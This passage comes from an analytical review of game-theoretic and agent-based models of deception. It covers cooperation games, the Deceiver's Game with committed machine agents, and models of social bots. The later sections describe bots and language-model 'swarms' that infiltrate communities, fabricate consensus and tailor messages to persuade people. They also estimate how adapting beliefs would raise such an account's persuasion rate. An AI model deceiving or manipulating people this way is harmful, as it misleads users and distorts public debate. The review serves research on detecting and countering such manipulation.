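McNally and Jackson illustrate the model with b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2. Here we also assume that deceiving lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1. In a population of cooperators, everyone earns 1. If disguises work 80% of the time, e is 0.84 and the first deceiver earns 1.5 × 0.84 − 0.1 = 1.16, so its strategy spreads. Once no cooperators are left, deceivers earn −0.1 because their disguises no longer gain them anything. Open defectors earn 0 and replace them, so deception destroys cooperation and then disappears. If disguises work only half the time, the first deceiver earns 0.8, which is less than cooperators earn, so its strategy cannot spread.

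Deceivers and cooperators can also coexist if cooperators get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson represent this with q = 1 − x_T. With the same numbers as before, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers, who all earn 0.35. An open defector would earn only 0.15, so it cannot invade. Cooperation survives, but everyone earns about a third of what they would in a population without deceivers. The deceivers' share is larger when deceiving reduces their payoff less, or when helping reduces the helper's payoff more relative to the benefit it provides. If their share grows too large, open defectors can invade and cooperation collapses.

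Deceiving is advantageous in this model only because cooperators choose whom to help. If they helped everyone, open defectors would receive as much help as deceivers without the burden of a disguise. McNally and Jackson therefore predicted that animals with more forms of cooperation would deceive more often, and tested this on 24 primate species. They gave each species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young, and compared the scores with the number of recorded deceptions.

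McNally and Jackson found more recorded deceptions in more cooperative species, both in the wild (p = 0.010) and when they included captive animals (p = 0.005). They controlled for brain structure, the species' evolutionary relationships and how much scientists had studied each species. They call the result initial support for their hypothesis. However, the records of deception are almost all anecdotes, and the scores show only whether a behaviour occurs, not how often. A correlation across species also cannot show that cooperation came first.

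### Knowledge as a public good

In the public goods game described in the first section, agents contribute to a pot that everyone shares. Sarkadi and colleagues treat the pot as a society's shared knowledge. Cooperators add truthful information, while defectors use what others add but contribute nothing. Deceivers add false information and pass for cooperators.

The researchers want to know how a society can avoid what Greco and Floridi (2004) called the Tragedy of the Digital Commons. In the original tragedy of the commons, each user gains by taking more of a shared resource, until together they ruin it. Agents can ruin shared information by exploiting it without contributing, or by polluting it with falsehoods.

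The simulation represents deceivers exploiting other agents' contributions, but not the harm that false contributions can cause. A deceiver's contribution is worth nothing, like a defector's, so replacing defectors with deceivers would not change the size of the pot. In reality, a false medical claim can do more harm than silence, because someone may act on it. To represent this, the program would have to let deceivers subtract from the pot.

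The 2021 model also contains no false beliefs. *When Less is More* (2025) comes closer to representing them with a coin-toss game in which the sender earns a reward for misleading the receiver, and the receiver earns one for getting the correct information. Success in that game depends on what the receiver concludes, whereas a deceiver in the public goods game gets its share of the pot whatever anyone believes.

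### What deceiving costs

Deceivers in the 2021 simulation pay a cost that depends on the rest of the population. Sarkadi and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

- Trust: t = (N − n_D) / N
- Cognitive load: (n_C + n_Int + n_Dec + n_P) × (1 − t) × (1 − skill)
- Leakage: n_Int × (1 − skill) × penalty
- Cost of deception: cognitive load + leakage

In a population of N agents, n_D are open defectors, n_C cooperators, n_Int interrogators, n_Dec deceivers and n_P punishers. The load grows with the number of agents a deceiver has to convince and shrinks as their trust increases. A deceiver also has to convince other deceivers, because deceivers take one another for cooperators.

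Take a population of 50 cooperators, 20 defectors, 10 deceivers, 10 interrogators and 10 loners, who sit the game out. The deceivers' skill is 0.5 and the penalty for deception is 0.8, the study's standard values. Then:

- t = (100 − 20) / 100 = 0.8
- Cognitive load = (50 + 10 + 10) × 0.2 × 0.5 = 7
- Leakage = 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4

The cost of deception is 11. If ten of the defectors become cooperators, trust rises to 0.9 and the load falls to 80 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4, which reduces the cost to 8. The cost is lower where trust is high, as truth-default theory would suggest.

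The load falls just as much if the ten defectors become deceivers instead, because deceivers look like cooperators and so count towards trust. If all the defectors in the 2021 model become deceivers, the society appears perfectly trustworthy and deceivers have no cognitive load. When McNally and Jackson let cooperators learn from experience, they assumed instead that deception becomes harder as it spreads, which can stabilise a mixed population.

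The formulas also show why few agents become interrogators. The program multiplies these costs by 4/99 when calculating an agent's payoff, because each player meets four of the 99 other agents. A deceiver in the original example receives 1.99 from the pot and pays 11 × 4/99 = 0.44, leaving 1.54 when calculated from unrounded figures. A cooperator nets 0.97 after its contribution and a small tax that supports those who police the game. An interrogator pays 0.5 for every cooperator and deceiver it might question, plus a smaller amount for punishing the deceivers it catches. Most of its costs come from questioning honest cooperators. Even with its share of the tax, it nets −0.22, well below the 0.3 that a loner earns.

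### Six games

Sarkadi and colleagues simulated six versions of the game that differ in who may police free-riders (defectors and deceivers). They ran each version 1,000 times at each of two imitation strengths, starting every run with defectors only.

Pool-punishers pay a fixed 0.7 before each game to maintain a common system of punishment, which the researchers compare to a centralised institution. Peer-punishers pay afterwards for each defector they punish, which represents decentralised enforcement. Neither can punish deceivers, so in some games interrogators punish them, and in others "hybrid" agents both punish defectors and interrogate deceivers. The table gives each group's average share of the population. "Cooperators" includes everyone who contributes, and the remaining agents are loners.

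| Game | Agents who police | Cooperators, strong imitation | Free-riders, strong imitation | Cooperators, weaker imitation | Free-riders, weaker imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no deceivers) | Pool-punishers and peer-punishers | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Pool-punishers and peer-punishers | 0.195 | 0.618 | 0.193 | 0.618 |
| 3 | Pool-punishers and interrogators | 0.187 | 0.594 | 0.187 | 0.592 |
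| 4 | Peer-punishers and interrogators | 0.203 | 0.599 | 0.202 | 0.601 |
| 5 | Pool hybrids | 0.134 | 0.602 | 0.139 | 0.601 |
| 6 | Peer hybrids | 0.770 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.493 |

Without deceivers, peer-punishers take over almost the whole population. When deceivers can enter and nobody can punish them, cooperators fall to about a fifth of the population. Under strong imitation, deceivers then make up 29% and open defectors 32%, so deception also brings back the free-riding that punishment had eliminated. Free-riders don't take over completely because agents do better by sitting out when hardly anyone contributes, and cooperation can start again among these loners.

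Adding interrogators as a separate group barely helps cooperation. In game 3, deceivers fall from 29% to 21% under strong imitation, but defectors rise from 32% to 38%. Cooperation recovers only under strong imitation in game 6, where the same agents punish defectors and interrogate deceivers, giving up some of their own payoff to do so. Under weaker imitation, free-riders still outnumber cooperators.

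The results of game 6 also varied widely between runs. Under strong imitation, peer hybrids made up 74% of the population on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, some runs must have ended far below the average. A society with these rules could still have a poor outcome.

### Why separate police fail

The payoff formulas explain the advantage of hybrids. Imagine that 99 agents all follow one policing strategy, and a single free-rider enters. The 99 earn between 1.94 and 1.97 each, and the newcomer earns:

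| The other 99 agents | Newcomer is an open defector | Newcomer is a deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-punishers | 0.17 | 2.97 |
| Interrogators | 2.97 | 1.37 |
| Peer hybrids | 0.17 | 1.37 |

Peer-punishers keep out defectors but not deceivers, and interrogators keep out deceivers but not defectors. Only the hybrids earn more than both kinds of newcomer, so neither can spread among them. The fall from 0.99 to 0.195 in game 2 is unsurprising, because a population of peer-punishers has no defectors to lower trust and no interrogators to cause leakage. The first deceiver therefore loses no payoff and goes unpunished.

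Hybrids are more vulnerable to plain cooperators, who contribute but leave the policing to others. When one cooperator joins 99 peer hybrids, a tax lowers its payoff by 0.02. Each hybrid loses the same amount by questioning it, but gets back a tiny part of the tax and finishes about 0.0002 ahead. With two cooperators, each hybrid must question both, and the cooperators finish 0.02 ahead. They can then spread, and a population of plain cooperators has no defence against deceivers.

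The recovery in game 6 therefore depends on whether the first cooperator switches back before a second one appears. Under the strongest imitation, where any lead is decisive, a hybrid never copies the lone cooperator. The weaker setting has an imitation strength of 1,000. In the Fermi rule, which models of this kind commonly use, an agent that compares itself with another copies it with probability

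1 / (1 + exp(−strength × lead)),

where the lead is the other agent's payoff minus its own. If Sarkadi and colleagues used this rule, a hybrid would copy the lone cooperator about 45% of the time, despite its slightly lower payoff. Policing then soon gives way to plain cooperation, and deceivers follow.

This would explain why imitation strength matters so much in game 6 and hardly at all elsewhere. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude from this difference that agents need to learn quickly how to identify and punish sources of deception. But even the weaker setting is very strong, since a lead of 0.01 would make copying almost certain. The recovery seems to depend on agents responding reliably to a difference of 0.0002, which people or programs with noisy information could hardly do.

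### Centralised and decentralised punishment

Sarkadi and colleagues recommend decentralised regulation of public knowledge, in which agents can check one another's claims. One of their examples is Silk Road, an illegal online market where users could look up a seller's record on a forum and earned rewards for exposing bad sellers. They also mention WT.Social, a social network whose members could remove material that broke its rules.

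The simulations support this recommendation only weakly, because the two kinds of enforcement differ mainly in how they reduce agents' payoffs. A pool hybrid loses a fixed 0.7 in every game, even if there are no free-riders. In a population of pool hybrids, a plain cooperator would earn about 1.98 and a hybrid only 1.25, so agents would soon stop policing. Real central institutions can spread their fixed costs over many people, and their officers receive salaries. The game also omits some problems with decentralised checking, such as the false praise and slander discussed earlier, because its interrogators never accuse an honest agent.

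Larger penalties reduced the number of deceivers wherever agents could impose them, but they increased total cooperation only in the games with hybrids. The increase was considerable with peer hybrids, but with pool hybrids it began only when the penalty exceeded 800, a thousand times its standard value. A higher tax encouraged peer hybrids in game 6, where it funded interrogation, but it encouraged deception in game 2, where it funded punishers who could do nothing about deceivers.

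When Sarkadi and colleagues raised communicative skill to its maximum, deception became evolutionarily stable even against peer hybrids. They take this as a warning about future machines that deceive skilfully. However, the result follows from the formulas, which multiply both load and leakage by 1 − skill. At a skill of 1, both are zero, however many interrogators there are. The result does not show whether machines could become that skilled, or whether interrogators would improve along with them.

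The researchers also report that the differences between the averages are statistically significant (p < 0.01). The differences are therefore unlikely to be due to randomness in the simulation, but this does not show that the model resembles any real society. A modeller can also make almost any difference significant by running more simulations. Under strong imitation, for example, defectors make up 32.4% of the population in game 2 and 34.9% in game 4, with a standard deviation of about 10 points in both. That gap is more than five standard errors over 1,000 runs, but it would be less than two over 100.

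Data on real deception would provide a better test. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest calibrating the model with figures on how often people lie, which show that a few people tell most of the lies. The deceivers in their simulation all have the same skill. The simulation also doesn't distinguish people from machines, since every agent chooses from the same strategies, earns the same payoffs and learns in the same way. It therefore cannot show whether adding machines to a human society would make deception more common.

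### Lowering the default of trust

In *Self-Governing Hybrid Societies and Deception*, Sarkadi (2024) returns to public goods games to study hybrid societies. He asks whether such societies can avoid a Tragedy of the Digital Commons, and how well they can withstand large-scale deceptive attacks, when agents have limited ability to adapt. He calls his answers tentative.

According to Song and colleagues, who include Sarkadi, agents have to lower their truth-default to restore resilient cooperation, which means allowing for possible deception when they decide how far to trust a stranger. This appears to be the main lesson of this work, though Song and colleagues add that it is cognitively demanding.

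Under the 2021 formulas, lower trust could make deception less profitable. In the earlier example, a deceiver's payoff was 1.54 and a cooperator's was 0.97 when trust was 0.8. Lowering trust to 0.6 would double the deceiver's cognitive load to 14 and reduce its payoff to 1.26, which is still higher than a cooperator's. Trust would have to fall below about 0.39 before deceivers did worse than cooperators, unless agents also used more interrogation or larger penalties.

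In these formulas, suspicion has no drawbacks for honest agents. Real agents would spend effort on it and sometimes reject true information, as the sceptical car buyer did. Distrust of strangers would also mainly affect newcomers. A model that left out these drawbacks would make low trust look better than it is.

### When hiding is expensive

In *Costly hide and seek pays*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) found that making deceivers lose more of their payoff to disguise themselves can encourage deception. They simulated the same three types as McNally and Jackson, but placed the agents on a grid where each plays only with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. A defector that exploits a cooperator earns 1 + r, while the cooperator loses r. Conditional cooperators recognise an open defector with probability p and refuse to help it. Deceivers lose γ in every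 game, and their disguise always fools cooperators.

If everyone plays with everyone else, a deceiver among cooperators earns 1 + r − γ, where γ is the cost of deception, while the cooperators earn 1. Deceivers therefore earn more than cooperators only if γ is less than r. Open defectors always earn more than deceivers because they avoid this cost.

On the grid, the three strategies can displace one another in a cycle. When p is 1, cooperators displace open defectors, open defectors displace deceivers, and deceivers displace cooperators. With r = 0.3, raising the cost γ from a low level increased the deceivers' share. A higher cost slows the deceivers' advance against cooperators, who can then drive back open defectors, the deceivers' main rivals. The deceivers' share began to fall with rising γ only after the open defectors had died out. Deceivers could coexist with cooperators at γ = 0.31,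 a cost that would have eliminated the deceivers if everyone had played with everyone else. Above about 0.4, deceivers could not survive.

Better detection of open defectors did not necessarily help cooperators either. At γ = 0.2, raising p reduced the number of open defectors, but deceivers took their place and the share of cooperators hardly changed. The reverse happened in game 3 of the 2021 study, where interrogators reduced deception and open defection increased. The two models use different games and rules of interaction, so their agreement suggests that the problem is not peculiar to one of them. When agents can free-ride both openly and in disguise, making one harder may only lead them to switch to the other.

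Szolnoki and Perc did not test what happens when cooperators can also see through disguises. They argue that the payoff that deceivers lose by hiding would then only be a disadvantage, so their result applies to disguises that always work. Deception would not necessarily increase in a marketplace that made fake accounts more expensive and also got better at finding them.

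## What happens when some machines in the population never change strategy?

In the population models described so far, every agent can abandon a strategy that earns too little, but many programs never do. A fact-checking program keeps checking claims even if its owner loses money on it, and a fake account keeps posting the same message even if nobody replies. Modellers represent such machines as committed agents, or zealots, which keep one strategy whatever they earn. The other agents, which represent people, adapt as before and may copy the machines or one another.

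Giving machines a fixed strategy lets modellers distinguish them from people, which the public goods simulations could not do. The distinction is crude because it depends only on whether an agent changes its behaviour, so it would misclassify a person who refused to change or a program that learned from its losses.

### The Deceiver's Game

Sarkadi and Lewis introduced the Deceiver's Game in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*. The finding mentioned earlier, that deception is stable only among agents who want to outdo others, comes from this game. Song and colleagues use a competitive variant, Deceiver's Game X, and place its agents on networks.

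The game has three strategies. Deceivers send whatever information, true or false, will lead others to a false belief. Truth-tellers are honest and check nothing. Investigators are also honest but pay to check what others tell them, much like the interrogators in the public goods games. With β for the benefit of deceiving someone, θ for the cost of deceiving and γ for the cost of checking, the agent named on the left receives:

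| | Meets a deceiver | Meets a truth-teller | Meets an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | β − θ | γ − θ |
| Truth-teller | θ − β | 0 | γ |
| Investigator | θ − γ | −γ | 0 |

These payoffs measure how far one agent finishes ahead of the other. A truth-teller who meets an investigator has a payoff of γ because the investigator spends γ on checking her, while she spends and receives nothing. One agent's gain is always the other's loss, so the population's payoffs add up to zero. The game can therefore show which strategy spreads, but not whether deception, like free-riding in the public goods game, makes the society poorer.

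Song and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.25, following Sarkadi and Lewis, and θ to 0.4 in their main simulations. Deceivers then beat truth-tellers by 0.1, truth-tellers beat investigators by 0.25, and investigators beat deceivers by 0.15. The three strategies therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Deceivers spread among truth-tellers until they are so common that investigators do better. Investigators then spread until deceivers are so rare that checking is wasted effort, and truth-tellers replace the investigators. Szolnoki and Perc also found a cycle of three strategies in their game on a grid.

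All three strategies earn the same if the population consists of 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators. Their average payoffs per encounter are then:

- Deceiver: 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0
- Truth-teller: 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0
- Investigator: 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0

In general, the population at this equilibrium is γ/β deceivers, (θ − γ)/β truth-tellers and (β − θ)/β investigators. The deceivers' share does not depend on θ, the cost of deceiving. If θ rose from 0.4 to 0.45, half the population would still deceive, while truth-tellers would rise to 40% and investigators would fall to 10%. Halving γ, the cost of checking, would halve the deceivers' share to 25%.

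The cycle exists only if the cost of deceiving (θ) lies between the cost of checking (γ) and the gain from deceiving (β). If deceiving costs less than checking, deceivers beat both other strategies and take over. If it costs more than it gains, truth-tellers beat both other strategies. With these payoffs, deception is therefore stable only when it costs less than checking, even among agents who want to outdo one another.

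### A penalty that helps deceivers

Song and colleagues add a parameter, ε, that is meant to penalise deceivers whom investigators expose. They give the deceiver's payoff against an investigator as

γ − θ − ε(γ − θ) = (1 − ε)(γ − θ).

Within the cycle, θ is greater than γ, so γ − θ is a loss, which multiplying by 1 − ε makes smaller. With the values above, a deceiver loses 0.15 to an investigator when ε is 0 and 0.03 when ε is 0.8. The equilibrium then has 66% deceivers, 8% truth-tellers and 26% investigators. Multiplying by 1 − ε penalises the deceiver only when θ is less than γ, because γ − θ is then a gain.

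The simulations match this algebra. As Song and colleagues raised ε, the population moved towards a mixture of deceivers and investigators with few truth-tellers. They concluded that exposure penalties alone do not end the cycle. But their formula, as printed, reduces the deceiver's loss, so this result is not evidence about real penalties. If exposure instead lowered deceivers' payoff by a further 0.4 and raised investigators' payoff by the same amount, the equilibrium would have 28% deceivers, 61% truth-tellers and 11% investigators. This problem does not affect the experiments with committed agents, which set ε to zero.

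### Adding honest machines

For these experiments, Song and colleagues put 900 agents on each of three networks. On a square lattice, every agent has four neighbours. In a scale-free network, agents also average about four neighbours, but a few hubs have many more. In a fully connected population, every agent interacts with all the others. The researchers fixed some randomly chosen agents as truth-tellers or as investigators, and the rest started with random strategies.

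An adaptive agent compares its total payoff with that of a randomly chosen neighbour, then uses the Fermi rule described earlier to decide whether to copy it. If the neighbour's payoff is 0.1 higher, the agent copies it 73% of the time, and if it is 0.4 higher, 98% of the time. In one update in 100,000, the agent tries a random strategy. When Song and colleagues removed these random trials on the lattice, the strategies typically cycled for a while before one took over permanently.

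Each run lasted long enough for every agent to have about 100,000 chances to change. Song and colleagues averaged the last 5,000 rounds of 20 runs, and looked for the number of machines that had the greatest effect:

| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Resulting deceivers | Committed investigators | Resulting truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
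| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Song and colleagues report deceivers and truth-tellers as shares of the adaptive agents, excluding the machines. Machines that always told the truth led more people to deceive, while machines that investigated led more people to tell the truth.

On the scale-free network, the effect first peaked with very few machines, at 2% (18 of the 900 agents) or 1% (nine). It then weakened, before a second, smaller peak at about 30%. One likely reason so few machines were needed is that agents add up their payoffs over all their neighbours. A deceiver on the lattice can earn at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, whereas a deceiving hub with 50 truth-telling neighbours earns 5, and almost any neighbour who compares payoffs with it will copy it.

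Adding up payoffs also complicates the comparison between networks. In the fully connected population, each agent sums 899 payoffs, so even a small advantage per encounter becomes a large difference in totals, and copying is almost automatic. The networks therefore differ in how strongly agents respond to payoffs as well as in who meets whom. Dividing each total by the number of neighbours would separate these two effects.

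### Why truthful machines increase deception

Song and colleagues explain that committed truth-tellers are ideal victims because they never retaliate and remain honest however often others deceive them. In the ordinary cycle, deceivers eventually run out of truth-tellers to exploit, but committed truth-tellers never disappear.

The payoffs suggest that honest machines help deceivers mainly by making investigation unprofitable, and less through what deceivers gain from them directly. In each meeting with a truth-teller, a deceiver gains 0.1, while an investigator loses 0.25 by checking someone who was honest. The resulting gap is 0.35, and more than two thirds of it comes from the investigator's wasted effort.

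In a fully connected population, we can calculate how many machines this takes. Suppose that no adaptive truth-tellers remain and that committed ones make up a share z of the population. Meeting any other agent moves investigators 0.15 ahead of deceivers, because an investigator gains 0.15 from a deceiver and a deceiver loses 0.15 to an investigator. On average, deceivers therefore lead investigators by

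0.35z − 0.15(1 − z).

This is zero when z is 30%. With fewer machines, investigators can still overtake deceivers and the cycle continues, but with more machines, deceivers stay ahead and every adaptive agent should end up deceiving.

The same reasoning works for committed investigators. Each one moves truth-tellers 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4 ahead of deceivers, while every other agent moves deceivers 0.1 ahead of truth-tellers. The two effects balance when committed investigators make up 20% of the population, and above that share every adaptive agent should end up telling the truth.

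### Do extra machines weaken the effect?

The thresholds of 30% and 20% exactly match the peaks Song and colleagues found in the fully connected population. But they also report that the effect weakens beyond each peak, which the calculation does not explain, and conclude that designers should calibrate the number of machines instead of maximising it.

The reported percentages appear to be shares of all 900 agents, not just the adaptive ones. When 30% of the agents are committed, the other 70% can all be deceivers, and the reported figure is 70.0%. When 20% are committed, the other 80% can all be truth-tellers, and the reported figure is 80.0%. If so, much of the decline occurs because there are fewer adaptive agents to count. With 40% committed investigators, for example, every adaptive agent would still tell the truth.

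On this reading, the effect on the lattice is also stronger than reported. With 13% committed truth-tellers, 85.1% of the whole population is 98% of the adaptive agents. The decline in the scale-free network is harder to explain this way, because the effect there weakened and then recovered while the number of adaptive agents fell steadily.

The model leaves out some good reasons not to fill a society with investigating machines. In a population of 20% committed investigators and 80% truth-tellers, each investigator loses 0.2 per encounter on average, and somebody has to bear that loss indefinitely. The people also stop checking for themselves. If the owner switched the machines off, the remaining truth-tellers would have no defence against the first deceiver.

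The thresholds depend on the competitive payoffs too. Committed investigators help truth-tellers partly because a truth-teller finishes 0.25 ahead of anyone who checks her. If people cared only about their own gains, a truth-teller would get nothing from being checked. With the other payoffs unchanged, it would then take 40% committed investigators instead of 20% to keep truth-tellers ahead of deceivers.

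### Investigators who make mistakes

The investigators in these simulations catch every deceiver they meet. Song and colleagues list this among the model's limits, and it is probably the most important.

We can estimate how much it matters by assuming that an investigator who misses a deception is deceived like anyone else and has still paid for the check. The investigator then finishes 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 behind the deceiver. If investigators detect a share p of deceptions, their average payoff against deceivers is

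0.15p − 0.35(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 70%. An investigator who misses more than three deceptions in ten loses to deceivers. There is then no cycle, because deceivers beat both of the other strategies.

As an earlier section noted, people who rely on cues detect lies only slightly better than chance, so investigators who judged a speaker's manner would fail this test. Investigators who could look up a garage bill might pass it. The advice to deploy investigators therefore applies best to claims that somebody can verify with reasonable effort.

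The simulations also place the machines at random. In the scale-free network, nine investigators could all be placed on agents with two or three neighbours, or one could be placed on the largest hub. An organisation deploying such machines would choose their positions, as would an opponent. Song and colleagues leave targeted placement to future work.

Finally, the machines in the model have no better memory, reasoning or accuracy than the people, and people respond to them exactly as they would to other people. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more dishonest when they delegated a task to an AI system. The model cannot capture this effect because its agents respond only to payoffs.

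### Machines committed to deceiving

Song and colleagues allow for committed deceivers in their model but do not report simulations of them. The payoffs imply that people would adapt to them fairly well. Investigators score 0.25 more than truth-tellers when they meet a deceiver and 0.25 less when they meet anyone else. In a fully connected population, every adaptive agent would therefore become an investigator only if committed deceivers made up more than half of the population. Below that share, the equilibrium still has 50% deceivers in total, so the machines would mostly replace people who would otherwise have deceived.

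Models of social bots (automated accounts that pose as people) reach a more worrying conclusion, that a handful of bots can influence a whole network. This is mainly because the simulated people do not learn from being deceived. They earn no payoffs and cannot adopt checking as a strategy, and they only decide what to say, believe or share.

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, based their model on the spiral of silence, the theory that people keep quiet when they think they are in the minority. Their silence makes the minority look even smaller, so more of its members fall silent. The bots in the model keep expressing one opinion whatever the others do. They only need to persuade people that the opinion is popular, not that it is right, and this gives people a false belief about one another's opinions.

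The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019) describes a simulation in which opinion was evenly divided at the start and, without bots, each side won half the time. When bots made up 2–4% of the network, their side could win 66% of the time, depending on the bots' position and how densely the network was connected. Ross and colleagues describe this as tipping the opinion climate in two out of three cases, but the same side would have won half of the cases without bots, so the bots changed the result in roughly one case in six.

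In this model, the most central account in the network determined the final consensus 60–70% of the time. *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) presents a later model by some of the same researchers. In that model, a spiral was more likely to spread through the whole network when its communities were better connected. A minority opinion had more places to survive when the network had many small, separate communities.

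Ross and colleagues based the individual agents' behaviour on empirical evidence, which most such models lack. The group's behaviour is harder to check. As Cabrera and colleagues point out, researchers studying social media can see only the opinions people express, so they cannot easily tell a silenced majority from a real minority.

### Weak bots and strong bots

A bot that tries to change people's beliefs faces a different problem, because people tend to listen to those who already agree with them. Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, used this tendency to reconcile two findings from studies of real platforms: bots have few human contacts and little direct influence on them, yet their messages can spread quickly and widely.

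Their model has 144 agents in a ring, each linked to its 12 nearest neighbours. Every agent holds three beliefs, and each belief has three possible values, such as three theories about the origin of a virus. When one agent sends a belief to another, the receiver adopts it with probability

1 − (number of beliefs on which they differ) / 3.

Two agents who agree on two beliefs out of three persuade each other two thirds of the time, and agents who agree on none never do. The researchers added a single bot whose beliefs never change. At the start, only the bot holds one particular belief, so the spread of that belief shows the bot's influence.

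Keijzer and Mäs varied the share of agents linked to the bot and the bot's share of all messages, each from 5% to 95%, and ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times. The bot was most successful when it had few links and sent few messages. The regression that best fits their results implies that about 94% of agents ended up with the bot's belief when both shares were at their lowest, and about 56% when both were at their highest.

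A busy bot quickly wins over its contacts on several beliefs at once. They then have little or nothing in common with their friends, who stop listening to them, so the bot's belief spreads no further. A quieter bot changes its contacts slowly, so they can still persuade their friends. A busy bot even ends up with fewer of its own contacts convinced than a quieter one. Keijzer and Mäs think some contacts dropped the belief because none of their friends repeated it to them.

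Even a "quiet" bot that sends 5% of all messages is more than seven times as active as the average person in the model, but the pattern also held in further runs that included bots about as active as a person. It held on lattices, in networks with one-way links, and when agents sent each message to all their neighbours at once. It did not hold when the bot was linked only to the twelfth of agents with the fewest connections, where being more active helped the bot slightly.

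In the model, one bot can convince more than half of the agents because they have no evidence about the world and hear only from one another and the bot. This would be very surprising on a real platform, so the levels of success are not credible as forecasts. The comparison between quiet and busy bots is more informative, though Keijzer and Mäs call it a largely untested hypothesis.

The bot's belief in this model can be true or false. Keijzer and Mäs point out that the same mechanism could apply to true beliefs. If scientists converge on the truth too quickly, they may leave the rest of the population too far behind to be persuaded. The model therefore describes the influence of any source with a fixed belief, and it models deception only if we assume that whoever runs the bot believes the message is false.

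### How much infiltration is too much?

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) represents falsehood more directly. Each message in the model has a quality, which includes its truthfulness, and a "fitness", which is how good it looks to people. The two are equal for messages written by people. Messages from bots have zero quality, but on average their fitness is at least as high as that of human messages.

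The accounts form a network of followers, and each has a feed that holds a limited number of recent messages. On its turn, an account either posts something new or reshares a message from its feed, choosing each message with a probability proportional to its fitness. If the feed contained only a false claim with a fitness of 0.9 and a true report with a fitness of 0.3, the account would choose the false claim 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% of the time when it reshared. This represents people who don't want to spread falsehoods but can't see the true quality of what they share.

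In Lou and colleagues' networks of 10,000 accounts, the average quality of messages fell abruptly once people followed about 1% of the bots. This percentage measures how far bots have infiltrated the human network, not their share of accounts. Above that level, making the false messages more attractive had little further effect. Lou and colleagues conclude that gaining followers does more damage than writing attention-grabbing content.

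They also tested bots that target influential people. This did slightly more harm than choosing followers at random when infiltration was low, but less harm when infiltration was high, because false messages accumulated in the limited feeds of the hubs while many less connected people received fewer of them. Keijzer and Mäs similarly found that bots with many links were no more successful when linked to influential agents, and that bots with few links did slightly better when linked to poorly connected ones.

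Having more followers helped the bots in Lou and colleagues' model but hindered those in Keijzer and Mäs's, because the two models use different rules for accepting messages. In the first, people judge a message only by how good it looks, so every additional follower is useful. In the second, they judge it by how much they have in common with the sender, so a bot that changes its followers too much isolates them. To predict which effect is stronger on a particular platform, researchers would have to measure how much its users care about who sends a message.

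Lou and colleagues compared their results with data more extensively than the other bot modellers did. On Twitter, articles from unreliable sources and articles from fact-checkers had almost the same distribution of popularity. The model reproduced this pattern with a low level of bot infiltration, but not without bots. In an earlier paper, the researchers had attributed the same pattern on Facebook to information overload and short attention spans, but they retracted that paper after finding an error in their analysis.

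In a second comparison, they used Twitter data on how often people and bots shared each unreliable article. Sharing by people rose more than proportionally with sharing by bots, and the model produced the same kind of relationship. However, they showed this in the model with people following half of the bots, which is far more infiltration than they needed for the first pattern.

With other settings, they could also make false messages more popular than true ones, as another study of Twitter had found. Because the model can match such different observations, matching any one of them is only weak support for its explanation. It shows that bots would be enough to produce these patterns, but people's taste for novelty might also produce them. A later version of the model by Truong and colleagues, known as SimSoM, adds tactics such as flooding a network with messages. *If It Looks Like a User*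 (2026), which describes SimSoM, says that simulators of social media usually rely on stylised settings and that researchers rarely test them against the results of real interventions.

### Swarms that adapt

The bots in these models repeat a fixed message. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of accounts run by language models that coordinate without human direction, infiltrate communities and imitate members' behaviour. These swarms would aim to fabricate consensus, which is also how the bots of Ross and colleagues succeed. A swarm would keep the same goal but could change how it pursues it.

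This difference could matter a great deal in the model of Keijzer and Mäs. A bot with fixed beliefs agrees with a randomly chosen person on two ninths of their beliefs on average, so its messages persuade that person about 22% of the time at first. An account that first learned what each person believed could agree with everyone on two beliefs out of three, and would then persuade them 67% of the time. It would also not need to change its contacts' other beliefs, so they would not drift away from their friends. The finding that busy bots reduce their own influence might therefore not apply to swarms.

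This is only an extrapolation from a simple rule, and direct evidence is scarce. In their warning, Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from projections and mention developments that could limit the damage, including growing public scepticism towards unverified content. The bot models cannot represent this growing scepticism because their agents never become more suspicious. The Deceiver's Game can, since people in it start investigating when deceivers become common, but its deceivers never learn to evade the investigators.

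*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of how opinions spread, suggests that such models could help to prevent swarms from creating artificial consensus. Researchers would first have to agree on what a swarm is. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), about the risks for Africa, proposes measuring the degree to which a campaign is swarm-like, since many campaigns combine automated accounts with political strategists, influencers and speakers of local languages. It recommends comparing centrally controlled accounts, adaptive systems and mixed human and machine campaigns under conditions that vary, for example, in trust in institutions and exposure to corrections. The centrally controlled accounts are most like the committed agents in the models above.

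## What do simulations with language-model agents add?

Fixed rules for a swarm that adapts its messages to each community would be hard to write. Researchers can instead use a language model, a program trained to continue text, to decide what each agent says and does. Every turn, the simulation sends the model a prompt describing the agent's role, its goals and what it can observe. The model replies in text, and the simulation extracts a message to the other agents and an action, such as a vote or a move.

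Language-model agents can take actions their designers never listed. An agent in the Deceiver's Game can only deceive, tell the truth or investigate, but a language-model agent can also hedge, change the subject or accuse someone else, in its own words.

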